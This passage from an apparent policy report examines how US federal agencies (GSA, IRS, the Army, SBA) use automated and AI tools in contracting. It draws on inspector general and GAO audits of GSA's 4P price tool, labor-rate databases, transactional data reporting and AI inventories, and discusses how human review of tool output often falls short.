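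GSA has also planned a much larger shared platform, a "Procurement Ecosystem" that would use AI to automate buying decisions, and on August 18, 2025 it asked companies how they would build it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December* (2025). The design has five stages and would draw on data from solicitations through contract performance. It would serve as many as 250,000 users and cover common goods and services, on which the government spends close to $500 billion a year. Josh Gruenbaum, then head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, hoped to put it together by the end of 2025. The agency's inventory had no entry under that name in April 2026, which may mean only that GSA was still planning it or had renamed it.

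One measure of the project's success is the number of contracts each contracting officer manages. Gruenbaum told Bloomberg Government that one officer should be able to take on "a much bigger load." That goal could conflict with human review, because officers with more contracts have less time for each one. The platform might save enough clerical work to make up for this. But GSA could also meet its target partly because officers check less, which would weaken its main safeguard. To tell the difference, GSA would have to measure how many errors officers catch as well as how many contracts they handle.

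### Contract tools at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published unusually detailed accounts of two contracting tools because it must assess the privacy risks of systems that handle personal data. The first, described in IRS's *AI Contract Document Toolbox* (2024), is a set of language-model tools for drafting and reviewing procurement documents, including market research and proposal evaluations. In October 2024 it was a proof of concept that the agency thought might become a pilot.

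The IRS listed ARC Select among its products and described it as an AI tool for evaluating proposals and selecting contractors. An employee could upload a company's proposal, and the model would draft an evaluation of its strengths and weaknesses for IRS staff to review during source selection. The model was openly available and had been trained on a huge amount of internet text. The IRS had fine-tuned, or further trained, some of the tools on procurement material such as the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

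The IRS required human review of everything the system drafted, to ensure accuracy and protect privacy and civil liberties. It did not describe what the reviewer had to do. A reviewer who compared each listed strength with the proposal would catch invented strengths, but would find a weakness the model had overlooked only by also reading the proposal independently.

Vendors were the other check. A vendor that found incorrect information in a solicitation or contract could tell the contracting officer, typically by email. A vendor could catch a wrong delivery date in a published document this way, but not an error in an evaluation, which bidders don't see before award. Only the agency's own reviewer can correct the draft evaluation in time.

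The second tool is simpler and much older. IRS staff produce about 10,000 contract documents a year, and reviews had found frequent errors in their clauses. The agency has used software to check the clauses since 2017, according to IRS's *Contract Clause Review Tool* (2025). The software searches a document for keywords and applies rules about which clauses must be there. For example, it would flag a contract that seemed to involve personal data but lacked the clauses the Privacy Act requires.

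The IRS answered "yes" on its own form to the question of whether this system uses AI, but it described a rules engine that it expected to expand with AI later. The expansion would make errors harder to trace. When a fixed rule misses a clause, staff can find the keyword that should have triggered it and correct the rule. A learned model's errors may not have such a simple explanation, so the IRS would need to test the model on contracts whose correct clauses it already knew.

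The tool's limited records could also make auditing difficult. The IRS does not store uploaded documents in the system, which protects sensitive data, and it described an audit trail of user logins. It also collects summary figures on missing and incorrect clauses, which could help identify a clause that repeatedly causes problems. But to check whether the tool missed an error in a particular contract, auditors would need the version the employee uploaded and the tool's results, and they would have to get both elsewhere.

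Neither tool prepares an IGCE, and the IRS's public inventory is not a reliable guide to what else its contracting staff might use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS's AI program, found 126 active uses in the agency's internal list as of June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research that it did not have to publish. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. GAO also found AI tools that were missing from the list, and 11 uses that the IRS had taken one to two years or longer to add. The IRS agreed to improve its quality checks.

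Staff cuts make the promised human review harder to carry out. The procurement office, which owns both tools, lost more than 40 percent of its staff in 2025, according to FedScoop's report on the same audit. The IRS has not shown that the cuts made its reviews worse, but they left fewer people to do them.

### Responsibility checks at the IRS and the Army

Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must also determine that the winning company is "responsible," which broadly means eligible for the work and able to do it. Staff have to look up the company in several government databases. An IRS official said in GovCIO's *How IRS is Leveraging AI-Driven Technology in Procurement* that the agency had deployed a bot that completes the whole process in about five minutes.

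The Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) also gathers a company's records for the contracting officer, who then decides whether the company is responsible. Such a bot mostly follows steps that people have defined, so its likely errors are confusing two companies with similar names or using an outdated record. The officer can catch both errors by checking the original records, but doing that every time would use up much of the time saved.

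If such bots follow only human-defined rules, they do not count as AI under M-25-21. An agency could then leave them out of its AI inventory, even though an error might cause a company to lose a contract.

### Defense Department uses

The Department of Defense, the government's largest buyer, is exempt from the inventory, so nobody can repeat the GSA search there. When GAO reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies, it left the department out of its comparison of inventories.

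Articles and individual accounts supply only a little of the missing information. The best example is still Novak's program office, with its 75 RFI responses, but that case concerned market research, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the department's AI-drafted cost estimates.

*AI in Contracting*, an article on the Defense Department media site DVIDS, argues for language models and automation because contracting staff cannot keep spending weeks on market research or months on a statement of work. It also warns that a model may give an unfounded answer when its training contains nothing relevant to a new idea. This is a serious weakness for defense market research, which often concerns equipment that few companies have ever made. A reviewer can easily find another price to compare for a help desk, which has thousands of precedents, but both the model and the reviewer have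 less information to draw on for a new type of sensor.

Defense staff have also had access to general chatbots, including NIPRGPT, which the IRS named among the tools in its own experiments. Staff could use such a chatbot for an estimate without creating a separate public record, as could staff using Copilot at a civilian agency. To learn how often this happens, an auditor would have to start with the Defense Department's usage logs and contract files.

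## Inspector general audits of GSA's automated price tools

GSA's Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) has repeatedly checked an older generation of the agency's pricing software against its contract files since at least 2009. Its auditors describe and test the software as automated pricing tools, so their findings are not about AI. But the contracting staff in these audits had the same task that an AI tool would give them, which was to decide whether to trust a computer's price comparison.

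Agencies across the government that order from a Multiple Award Schedule contract may rely on GSA's determination that the prices are fair and reasonable instead of making their own. Customers bought $11.2 billion of products through the schedule in fiscal 2024, according to GSA OIG's *The Processes FAS Uses to Ensure It Awards and Collects Accurate Product...* (2026).

### How the 4P tool works

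GSA began by piloting Price Point, a commercial market research tool from XSB, in 2011, according to GSA OIG's *FAS's Use of the 4P Tool on Contract and Option Awards Often...* (2022). After fiscal 2016, GSA's Federal Acquisition Service (FAS) moved to its own 4P tool, which still used XSB's data service. In October 2025, FAS replaced 4P with the Compliance and Pricing Reporting Portal (CPRP), which does the same job with the same underlying data.

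The main argument for automating price checks is the number of items to check. XSB's *Improving Acquisition of Commercial Items* (2023) puts the average catalog on GSA Advantage, the agency's online store, at more than 4,000 items. It describes a contracting officer who checked a sample by googling three alternative prices for each item. Such samples often covered less than a tenth of the catalog.

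In the version that GSA OIG audited in 2022, a comparison worked like this:

1. Contracting staff uploaded the products and prices that a company was offering.
2. The software searched government catalogs, and about 40 commercial websites, for items with the same manufacturer and part number.
3. It took the lowest government price as the baseline, leaving out extremely low outliers.
4. It added a percentage to the baseline to get the "market threshold," the highest price that staff should consider without further justification.

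The percentage allowed above the baseline shrank as the price rose. The threshold was $65 for a baseline of $50 and $1,200 for a baseline of $1,000. An offer of $64 for the $50 product would therefore fall within the threshold, even though another contractor was already charging the government 22 percent less.

Staff received the results in a report that opened with an overview tab showing the totals. One report from 2020 covered 441 products offered by a company. The tool found comparisons for 250 of them, of which 202 were within the threshold and 48 were above it. It found no comparisons for the other 191.

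Some of these matches can be "self-hits," in which the tool finds only the contractor's own listing. Suppose a company already sells a lamp through GSA for $80 and offers it again at $80 when its contract comes up for renewal. If the tool finds no other seller, it compares $80 with $80 and reports the price as within the threshold. In 2022 the overview tab counted such a match as market research.

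GSA has since changed the formula twice. In July 2023, GSA (2023) showed contractors a test model that started from an average instead of the lowest price. For a DeWalt saw offered at $433.76, the model averaged the median price that agencies had paid, the average catalog price and the lowest catalog price, which came to $387.52. Adding 20 percent gave a threshold of $465.02, so the offer passed. It would have failed under the old threshold of $383.41. GSA adopted a new model that October.

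The second change, Pricing 2.0, took effect on June 5, 2026, according to the consultancy Winvale. ExecutiveGov reported that the change halves the added percentage and caps the baseline at the lowest commercial price, excluding outliers. The table compares the thresholds from the 2022 audit with those in GSA's *Steps to Calculate the Market Threshold Price* (2026).

| Baseline price | Threshold in the 2022 audit | Threshold since June 2026 |
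|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.50 | $1.25 |
| $50 | $65.00 | $57.50 |
| $100 | $129.47 | $114.74 |
| $1,000 | $1,200.00 | $1,100.00 |
| $5,000 | $5,500.00 | $5,250.00 |

For products with estimated annual sales of $100,000 or more, a second calculation can lower the new threshold further, but not raise it.

GSA's instructions seem to contain a drafting mistake. The inflation adjustment divides the current consumer price index by the sum of the previous 18 months' indexes, which would turn a $50 baseline into less than $3. GSA presumably means the average, and the software may well use it, but nobody could reproduce a threshold by following the published steps.

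None of the GSA OIG audits described here evaluates either new formula. The auditors wrote in February 2026 that they had not assessed the 2023 model, and their August audit tested how well the tools match products but did not test how they set the threshold.

### Whether any part of the tool is AI

XSB describes part of GSA's automated price tools as AI. The company calls product matching an AI problem because suppliers describe the same item in so many ways. It counted more than 100 versions of the name Black & Decker in government catalogs, and the drill with part number DW235G also appears as DEWDW235G and BLADW235G. On its product page, *Improving Public Procurement & The Acquisition of Commercial Items*, XSB says an "AI engine" standardizes such data. It does not explain what kind of AI this is, and it attributes other functions to business rules agreed with GSA.

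GSA leaves the tool out of its main AI inventory table, and the threshold formula is fixed arithmetic. Even so, in Federal News Network's *The nexus between data management tools transparency and procurement policy* (2024), a contractors' coalition discussed the pricing algorithm as a "black box" and as a guide for AI policy.

The 4P tool is best described as a rule-based price calculation that depends on product matching, and the supplier calls that matching AI. White House memo M-25-21 does not cover the threshold calculation, but it could cover the matching if XSB's software learned to match products from data. The auditors tested the tool's results but did not test how XSB's matching works.

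### The 2019 audit of labor-rate tools

The 4P tool covers products. For services such as the help desk, GSA staff used CALC and CODCD, two searchable databases of hourly rates from existing contracts. GSA OIG's *FAS's Use of Pricing Tools Results in Insufficient Price Determinations* (2019) examined 30 service contracts and found that staff had relied on invalid comparisons in 25 of them.

One contracting officer pricing a "Helpdesk/Desktop Specialist" searched for "Specialist," and the results included warehouse, graphic and transportation specialists. Another averaged 12 rates for a security engineer, got $140.37 an hour and accepted an offer of $139.70. The auditors considered only two of the 12 rates comparable. Five of the others came from one company's canceled contract. The two comparable rates averaged $114.60, so the government agreed to pay about 22 percent more.

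At least a quarter of CALC's records were incomplete, inaccurate or duplicated. Staff had analyzed only 27 percent of the labor categories offered in the sampled contracts, but the unexamined rates also went into the tools and were then used as evidence for later contracts.

GSA agreed with the findings but refused to suspend the tools while it fixed them, arguing that a suspension would reduce efficiency and raise costs. It replaced CALC with a version called CALC+ in April 2022. GSA OIG's follow-up, *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2023), found that the promised data controls had not carried over to the new tool. It also found that none of the five recent contracts checked fully complied with the guidance on documenting a search.

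### The 2022 audit of the 4P tool

For the main audit of 4P, GSA OIG selected 30 of the 204 contracts that staff had used the tool to award or extend in 2020. Annual sales under these contracts ranged from about $24,000 to $102 million. The auditors chose the sample by judgment, so its percentages do not apply to the other 174.

In 25 of the 30 cases, the contractor had to disclose its commercial sales practices, meaning the prices and discounts it gives commercial customers. Under GSA's rules, staff were supposed to seek the price the contractor gives its most favored customer. In 18 of the 25 cases, staff recorded the disclosure in the file but based their decision on the 4P results.

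The tool compares a company's price with those of its competitors, but the rules called for a comparison with what the same company charges other buyers. For example, a company might sell a chair to a retail chain for $100 and offer it to GSA for $125. If the lowest competing price on government contracts is $120, the tool reports that $125 is within the threshold. The contracting officer would know to ask for $100 only from the disclosure.

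The other five contractors reported their government sales instead of disclosing commercial prices. For three of these contracts, 4P was the only price analysis. In total, staff relied on the tool in 21 of 30 cases. They made 12 of those decisions after GSA told them in writing, in July 2020, to use pricing tools only as part of a larger evaluation.

The auditors identified three flawed practices besides this reliance on the tool alone. In 11 of the 30 contracts, staff accepted prices based on self-hits. In seven of these, 89 to 100 percent of the products researched had no other match. GSA awarded an emergency exit sign this way at $50.85, while the auditors found the same sign on Amazon for $40.93. FAS officials agreed that self-hits should not count as competitive research, but said that they still help staff spot duplicate items and confirm the size of a requested price increase.

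In four contracts, staff accepted prices even though the tool had found cheaper commercial offers. One company proposed 652 products, and contracting staff accepted every price, although the report listed a lower commercial price for 177 of them, in some cases 44 percent lower. The overview tab showed only government comparisons, so staff would have had to open the full report to see the cheaper offers. FAS had left commercial prices off the overview because the tool covered only about 40 websites, found few commercial matches and drew on prices that change quickly. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they do not justify leaving a price the tool has found off the overview.

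Finally, staff ignored the tool's warnings. Nine contracts included products priced above the threshold, and in seven of them staff neither asked for a justification nor negotiated a lower price. Sixteen contracts included products with no price comparison, and in 11 of them staff did no further research. GSA's user guide only "encouraged" staff to take these steps.

The auditors also compared 113 baseline prices with the approved price lists and found that 24 (21 percent) did not match. One price had changed in July 2014, but the tool was still using the old one in October 2020. Another product had a baseline of $22.56 when the contract price was $11.02. On GSA's sliding scale, that error would have raised the threshold from about $16 to about $32.

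Most of the wrong prices were too low, which makes the tool stricter and may lead staff to challenge reasonable offers. The rest were too high and could have cost the government money.

FAS objected that 113 products were not a statistically significant sample and that most of the mismatches were temporary sale prices, which the tool included on purpose. FAS was right about the sample, which cannot establish an error rate for the whole tool. But FAS had no evidence of the sale prices when the auditors asked for it, and sales could not explain baselines above the contract price.

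GSA OIG made seven recommendations:

1. oversight to ensure that staff use the tool only as part of a wider negotiation;
2. a user guide that requires further analysis where the old one encouraged it;
3. training on the new guide;
4. checks that staff follow it;
5. commercial prices on the overview tab;
6. a flag for products with no competitive research, and a match rate that excludes self-hits;
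7. procedures to keep the prices accurate and current.

FAS accepted most of the recommendations but refused to make staff justify paying more than the lowest commercial price. The recommendation on accurate, current prices remains open. GSA has made progress on some of the others. Its policy now calls for manual research when a product has only self-hits. Pricing 2.0 also builds the lowest commercial price into the threshold, which goes further than showing it on the overview tab.

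### Transactional Data Reporting

Prices that agencies have paid should be better evidence than catalog prices. In 2016 GSA began a pilot of Transactional Data Reporting (TDR), in which contractors report each month what agencies bought and what they paid. In return, contractors no longer have to disclose their commercial sales practices. This arrangement works only if the data are good and staff use them.

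GSA OIG has repeatedly found problems with both the data and how staff used them. Its auditors reported in 2018 that FAS could not verify the data, and in 2021 that staff were not using them to negotiate prices. Their September 2022 report, summarized by FEDweek, covered another 20 awards. Many staff had no access to the data or did not understand them, so they mostly compared offers with other government contracts, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog Again Pushes GSA to End Contracting Pilot Program* (2022). In 2023 the auditors called the data "almost entirely inaccurate, unreliable, and unusable."

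ExecutiveGov's *OIG Report Calls on FAS to Scrutinize Pricing When Consolidating MAS Contracts* describes a 2024 audit of 19 consolidated contracts, each formed when GSA merged several contracts into one. The audit found that staff again relied mainly on other government prices for the contracts in the TDR pilot.

In the September 2022 audit, GSA OIG urged GSA to cancel the TDR pilot and to tell other agencies to judge schedule prices for themselves. GSA rejected both recommendations, saying that TDR was valuable and that its schedule prices were more than reasonable, Federal News Network reported. GSA has since decided to extend TDR to the entire schedule.

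In a 2025 warning about this expansion, the auditors said that FAS analyzes prices under TDR mainly by running its automated tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA's newly expanded acquisition data reporting program is riddled with 'shortcomings,' watchdog says*. They argued that this does not use the government's buying power. As companies stop disclosing their commercial prices, staff also lose an independent figure they could use to tell when the tool's threshold is too generous. Since TDR prices now help to set that threshold, errors in the data can affect both the tool and the evidence staff might use to check it.

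### Price differences and human review

GSA OIG's *Federal Agencies Are at Risk of Overpaying for Products in the Multiple...* (February 2026) compared the lowest and highest schedule prices for each of 100 frequently purchased products. For 77 of them, the highest price was more than 50 percent above the lowest.

Some of these gaps came from bad data. One water filter appeared at prices from $7.27 to $155.91, a difference of 2,045 percent. After the auditors corrected apparent errors, the range was $59.88 to $155.91, or 160 percent. After similar corrections to the other products, prices for 71 of the 100 still varied by more than 50 percent, and 33 of those by more than 100 percent. The auditors had focused on products with high price variability, so these figures do not describe the schedule as a whole.

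The contract files show how contracting officers reviewed prices the tool had flagged. In one case, 28,306 products exceeded the tool's threshold, and the contracting officer researched 15 of them. On that basis, the officer documented that all 28,306 prices were fair and reasonable, although one price was 1,125 percent above the threshold. In another case, an officer researched 210 of 18,993 products that exceeded the threshold or had no comparison, then approved all 18,993.

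Nobody could have researched all 28,306 products, which at ten minutes each would take one person about 4,700 hours, or two and a half years of work. But the officer could have sorted the list by how far each price exceeded the threshold and started at the top. The 4P guide had suggested using the report to set priorities for negotiation.

In two other files, the officer's description of the 4P results should have raised questions. In one, the officer called a company's prices competitive although they ranged from 99 percent below the threshold to 505 percent above it. In the other, the officer wrote that all items were within 5 percent of the threshold, although 302 of 2,392 exceeded it by more than 5 percent.

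The auditors also asked for the evidence supporting the price in 85 transactions. FAS had none for 63, and only 15 of the remaining 22 had adequate documentation. Without records, it is impossible to tell whether anyone checked a price.

FAS's commissioner replied that the findings lacked context and that what agencies pay matters more than the catalog price, because they can negotiate discounts on individual orders. FAS had also analyzed the products the auditors examined and said that agencies paid less than the lowest commercial price in 90 percent of the cases with commercial data. But the analysis compared commercial prices from October 2025 with purchases made between April 2023 and March 2024, and it covered only 55 percent of the relevant transactions. The auditors added that agencies can place orders below $350,000 without competition and usually pay the catalog price when they do.

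GSA agreed to resume asking contractors to lower, withdraw or explain unusually high prices, under a program FAS last ran in 2021. The program could identify overpriced products already on the schedule, which 4P mostly missed because staff used it only for new offers and contract changes. The commissioner disagreed that the pricing tools contained systemic data errors, and again declined to advise agencies to make their own price determinations, calling that duplicative.

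### The 2026 test of 4P and its successor

The August 2026 audit again examined the part numbers that every comparison depends on. GSA OIG took 52 part numbers from sales that contractors had reported in February and June 2024, worth $19.1 million in total, and had FAS run them through 4P. The auditors later ran the same sample through CPRP.

| Result for the 52 part numbers | 4P | CPRP |
|---|---|---|
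| Prices from all available sources | 12 | 11 |
| Prices from two sources or fewer | 40 | 41 |
| No prices at all (included in the row above) | 9 | 18 |
| No TDR prices | 31 | 36 |

The last row is the most surprising. All of these part numbers came from sales that contractors had reported in the TDR data, yet the 4P tool returned no TDR price for 31 of them.

The auditors acknowledged that they ran CPRP at a different time from 4P but did not say when. They expected 4P to find sales from the previous 12 months. If CPRP has the same limit and they ran it after its launch in October 2025, the 2024 sales would have been too old to appear. That might explain some of the missing TDR prices but not the missing catalog and commercial prices, although sellers may have dropped some of the products in the meantime. The test therefore gives no sign that CPRP is better than 4P, but it is weaker evidence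 that CPRP is worse.

The auditors also chose these products by judgment rather than at random, from three top-selling categories, so 12 of 52 is not an error rate for the whole program. Twelve of the 52 part numbers were for two-way radios and their add-ons, which are unusually hard to match.

Inconsistent part numbers account for many of the failures. The manufacturer's number for a Gerber multi-tool is 07400, but the auditors found six numbers for it in GSA Advantage. They also found 12 versions of HP's name. One contract listed a Samsung monitor under four incorrect part numbers, all of which GSA had approved.

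For an Igloo cooler, for example, the 4P tool reported a median catalog price of $63.29. When the auditors included listings under other versions of the part number, the median fell by $3.33 to $59.96. They described this as a 5.3 percent overstatement, but they calculated that as a share of the tool's own price. Measured against the corrected price, the tool was 5.6 percent too high. The error is modest, smaller than the roughly 15 percent that GSA's current formula adds to a product in this price range. But a contracting officer would have had no way to notice it, because $63.29 is a plausible price for a cooler.

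The tool gives more warning when it finds nothing. In one contractor's file of 71,493 products, it returned no market research for 1,692 and only self-hits for 12,216, together 19 percent of the file. It apparently found some outside comparison for the other 81 percent, far more products than anyone could have checked by hand. GSA's policy calls for manual research on the remaining 13,908, which would take about 2,300 hours at ten minutes each. Contracting staff told the auditors that bad part numbers "heavily impacted" the quality and efficiency of their work.

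GSA's controls did not fix the problem, partly because they compared one unreliable source with another. A data quality dashboard checks whether the part number in a contractor's TDR report matches the one in its catalog, so it misses an error that appears in both. When the numbers differ, FAS informs the contractor but does not require a correction. FAS analysts are also supposed to verify part numbers when they visit contractors, but had not done so in 12 of the 20 visit reports the auditors reviewed.

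FAS's acting commissioner agreed with one of the six recommendations, to give staff better tools and guidance for manual research, and partially agreed with the other five. According to GSA OIG's summary of the reply, she argued that the 2024 data were out of date and that FAS's systems can group similar items even when their part numbers differ. The auditors cited CPRP's user guide, according to which the tool's results include only products with the same manufacturer, part number and unit of measure. The cooler example also suggests that the grouping does not always work. But the auditors did not measure how often it succeeds, so FAS may be right that it works for many products.

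She also objected to the idea that every product should have one standard part number, and FAS has a point. One manufacturer sells a sanding disk in several sizes under the single number 710W. A contractor's 3-inch disk costs $20.75, and its 8-inch disk costs $86.43. If every seller used the official number, the tool could treat these as the same product. Contractors add suffixes to distinguish the sizes, but the suffixes vary by contractor, so the tool cannot match the same size across contracts. GSA needs to record the size separately. GSA OIG's sixth recommendation allows this, because GSA OIG recommended a way to compare such products without prescribing standard numbers.

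Finally, the acting commissioner said that the auditors had not shown how much the problems cost, and that the new pricing algorithm would save about $643 million a year, the midpoint of an estimated range. The auditors did not review this figure because FAS gave them no support for it during the audit. Savings of that size would equal nearly 6 percent of the schedule's product sales in fiscal 2024. To test the claim, GSA would have to compare what agencies paid for the same products before and after June 2026, and account for products that contractors withdrew rather than discounted.

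The auditors showed that the tools miss comparisons and that staff often accept prices without enough analysis, but they did not estimate how much the government overpaid as a result.

### Lessons for AI tools

The findings about human review are the most likely to apply to AI. A contracting officer was responsible for every award in these audits, so each one formally had human review, but the review of the 28,306 products covered only 15 of them. An AI tool that analyzes even larger catalogs would give the same staff more exceptions to check, unless GSA also decides which ones they must review.

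The audits do not establish why staff relied on the tools so heavily. Possible causes include automation bias, workload, weak guidance and an overview page that left out the lower prices. Such omissions are a particular risk with language models, because users often read only the summary.

Bad records would also affect an AI tool that drew on them. If GSA's planned LaborMatch IQ used the same data, it could retrieve a canceled contract's rate as easily as CALC did. As the move from CALC to CALC+ shows, an agency that replaces a tool has to demonstrate that the fixes made to the old one also work in the new one.

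The audits are a poor guide to how often or in what way AI would be wrong. The 4P tool usually failed by returning too few matches or none, and a user who gets a blank result at least knows to look elsewhere. A language model might instead invent a price. Auditors with the same data and a correct formula can recalculate the threshold, which is simple arithmetic. A language model's answer may not be reproducible, so saving the original output matters more. GSA often failed to keep good records even for its simpler tools.

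AI might do better at matching company names, since software that learns from examples could recognize that "HPI" and "Hewlett Packard" are the same company. XSB already advertises this kind of matching. But the software could also combine products that only look alike. The auditors found that sellers used one part number, CF230A, for both new and remanufactured toner cartridges. A tool that treated these as the same product would return more prices and might look better in a test like the one in August 2026, which counted missing comparisons but not false ones.

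## GAO and inspector general reviews of AI in contracting

GAO's May 2026 report, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, covers the tasks that agencies want AI to help with, including market research and proposal review. It draws on interviews, published studies and an expert panel. GSA's inspector general had run part numbers through the price tools and checked the results, but GAO did not test any tools. Its report is therefore better evidence of what people expect from AI than of how often AI makes mistakes.

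### Small business offices and an abandoned tool

GAO worked on the report from September 2024 to May 2026. Its literature search covered the previous five years, and it kept 52 of the 316 studies it found. It interviewed officials at the Army, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Office of Personnel Management and the National Science Foundation. It also chose 11 experts from a list of 49, and those 11 met online on July 31 and August 4, 2025.

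Most of the panelists were academics or consultants. One worked for OpenAI and another in public sector sales at the chipmaker Intel, so both knew the technology well but had an interest in its adoption. Some of the literature was also largely opinion. GAO describes the MITRE survey by Barlow and colleagues as a qualitative analysis informed by expert interviews. It also cites a 2025 paper by Novak and colleagues based on a one-day symposium and a series of interviews. Where these sources agree that AI could speed up market research, they are mostly reporting expert opinion, with few measurements to support it.

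Nearly every agency that awards contracts has an Office of Small and Disadvantaged Business Utilization, which advocates for small firms. Its staff help find small companies for planned purchases, so they do some market research. GAO does not list cost estimates among the offices' main activities.

Officials from all four small business offices told GAO that they did not use AI for anything, even though GAO had picked the four agencies for their relevant experience with AI. Their answer applies only to those offices. The Army's contracting staff, for example, have the DORA bot to look up companies' records. GAO also relied on what the officials said, and they may not know whether a colleague has asked a chatbot for a list of suppliers.

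Officials at one agency said their agency had built an AI tool for market research but could not afford to maintain it. GAO did not name the agency or report the tool's cost or accuracy, so it is unclear whether the tool worked. Dropping it may have been safer than using it without maintenance, since an outdated tool could keep recommending firms that have merged or closed. The Small Business Administration (SBA) also once had a public tool, GovCon Match, that used machine learning to match small businesses with agencies that needed their products. Officials from SBA and two of the small business offices said they would like to explore AI for market research.

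GAO found AI in use in programs that fund research and development at small companies. One agency used a commercial tool to match proposals to reviewers based on the reviewers' recorded expertise. Another used AI for due diligence, such as looking for undisclosed foreign connections or overlapping awards. Some agencies receive more than 2,000 of these proposals a year, which makes such tools attractive. GAO gave no error rates for either tool.

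Even a reviewer-matching tool can affect who wins. If the tool wrongly records someone's expertise, the wrong person may judge a proposal, or a qualified reviewer may never see that proposal. One panelist worried that a tool would keep choosing the same reviewers. Another suggested instructing the tool to leave out anyone who had reviewed proposals recently.

### Risks and proposed controls

Many of the concerns about market research involved data. Companies must register on SAM.gov, the government's vendor website, to do business with agencies, so a search limited to SAM.gov misses firms that have never sought federal work. Companies update their own entries in SBA's Dynamic Small Business Search, another common source, and some may be out of date. Officials at one agency said that AI might suggest a firm because of its past contracts without checking whether another firm would be better.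 Staff sometimes know of better firms through informal contacts.

GAO acknowledges that people who search the same databases also make mistakes, but it adds that AI brings extra risks of automation bias and of systematic error, in which a tool repeats the same kind of mistake. A tool that favors companies with past federal sales could leave a small help-desk company out of every search, for every office that uses the tool, while an analyst who overlooks the company once may come across it next time.

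One panelist stressed that staff must be able to trace the results to their sources. Suppose a tool lists a small help-desk company in March and a much larger company buys it in June. If each entry gives its source and date, staff can easily check before a September award whether the firm still counts as small, but without that information they may not realize they need to check.

Another panelist proposed using two language models to compile agencies' forecasts of planned purchases. The first would draft the forecast, and the second would compare the draft with the source documents. The panelist said this could reduce false information but would not eliminate it, so staff would still have to review the output and test the method against their current one.

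The same approach could work for an IGCE. A second model might check the $95 rate against the source document and flag that it was for a network engineer, unless the document had the wrong job title.

Panelists suggested simple rule-based software that would check proposals for eligibility and length and list each violation for a person to review. One panelist described a more advanced system that would take the evaluation criteria and rating scale, pull the relevant passages from a proposal and draft an argument for a particular rating. A human reviewer would decide the final rating.

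With that system, reviewers decide only after the software has selected the evidence and generated an argument for an answer. An agency could reduce the software's influence by having reviewers record their own ratings first, but they would save less time.

GAO lists several other risks of using AI to review proposals. A tool could pass a noncompliant proposal, reject a compliant one or invent information. It could also expose a company's unpublished research, which one panelist called applicants' primary concern. An improper AI-based evaluation could violate the FAR. Losing bidders can ask the agency to explain its decision, and a panelist thought vague AI-written feedback would make legal challenges more likely.

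The panelists proposed these controls:

- testing a tool's accuracy before and during use;
- retrieval-augmented generation, so that answers draw on the documents supplied;
- a formal appeals process that could trace an AI decision back to its rationale;
- telling applicants when AI helps to review their material;
- human review of any feedback before companies receive it.

Some of these work better for proposals than for market research. A company can appeal when an agency rejects its proposal, but a company missing from a list of possible suppliers probably does not know the list exists. Accuracy tests could help in both cases if the agency looks for suitable firms the tool missed.

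Human review also takes time, and a panelist discussing AI-drafted reports said that finding and correcting frequent errors could use up the time AI saves. GAO did not estimate how frequent errors would have to be for this to happen in market research or proposals. It also did not recommend that agencies adopt any of the panel's controls. Its only recommendation concerned SBA's failure to publish its AI inventories.

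### SBA's missing inventories

SBA sets small business contracting goals for agencies and reviews planned purchases to recommend set-asides, so an AI error at SBA could affect contracts across the government. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law called for public inventories of AI uses, but SBA did not publish its first until March 12, 2026.

SBA gave GAO different explanations for different years. For 2021 to 2023, it said it believed it had no AI uses to report, although it had a machine-learning tool that assessed the fraud risk of applications for pandemic loan forgiveness and automatically cleared those rated low-risk. Officials said they had missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

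In 2024 SBA compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to the White House budget office. There was no record of the main decisions, and the responsible staff had left. SBA also changed chief information officers several times early in the second Trump administration, according to FedScoop.

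SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 to review them and update its policies. Officials said in April 2026 that the pause was still in effect, even though the agency had started seven pilot or pre-pilot projects since June 2025. SBA's first inventory could make the agency seem further along than it was, because it lists seven uses with operational dates in 2025. Officials told GAO that these uses had no end users and were not close to full implementation.

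GAO recommended that SBA write down who is responsible for the inventory and how to prepare it, and document important decisions. SBA agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. A House bill, H.R. 8664, would direct SBA to carry out the recommendation and send Congress a plan within 45 days of enactment, according to Congress Docket, an online bill tracker.

SBA's inspector general found more problems in September 2026. FedScoop reported that the agency still had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses. Its AI governance board had not met. The auditors also found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. They considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. An agency could similarly argue that a tool that flags proposals as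 noncompliant is not high-impact.

SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect information on AI uses from across the agency and update the inventory at least once a year. Given the inspector general's findings, the absence of a contracting tool from SBA's public record, especially before 2026, is weak evidence that the agency had none. The findings are not evidence that SBA used AI badly in contracting.

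### GAO's reviews of AI purchases and generative AI

In April 2026, GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO examined how agencies had bought AI, what problems they had faced, and whether they were ready to share what they had learned.

None of the 13 AI tools GAO reviewed was built for market research or cost estimates. They include facial comparison for airport security, seizure detection for veterans and targeting for an Army combat vehicle. Staff could have used two general chatbots, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and GSA's USAi, to draft an independent government cost estimate (IGCE), but GAO examined how the government acquired the chatbots, not any estimates staff had drafted with them.

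Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed for the review, including the Department of Commerce, said that choosing methods for evaluating AI was hard. GSA officials said they were putting leading models on USAi through a set of performance tests and tracking the results over time. This could help GSA notice when a model gets worse, but a model could do well on general tests and still pick the wrong hourly rate.

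GAO also found that Defense, DHS, GSA and Veterans Affairs (VA) did not systematically record lessons from their AI purchases. VA retired a suicide prevention tool in 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost, but officials did not document the lessons. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not record that a damage assessment model had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart. A contracting office could lose equally useful knowledge, such as that a chatbot confuses help-desk and network jobs.

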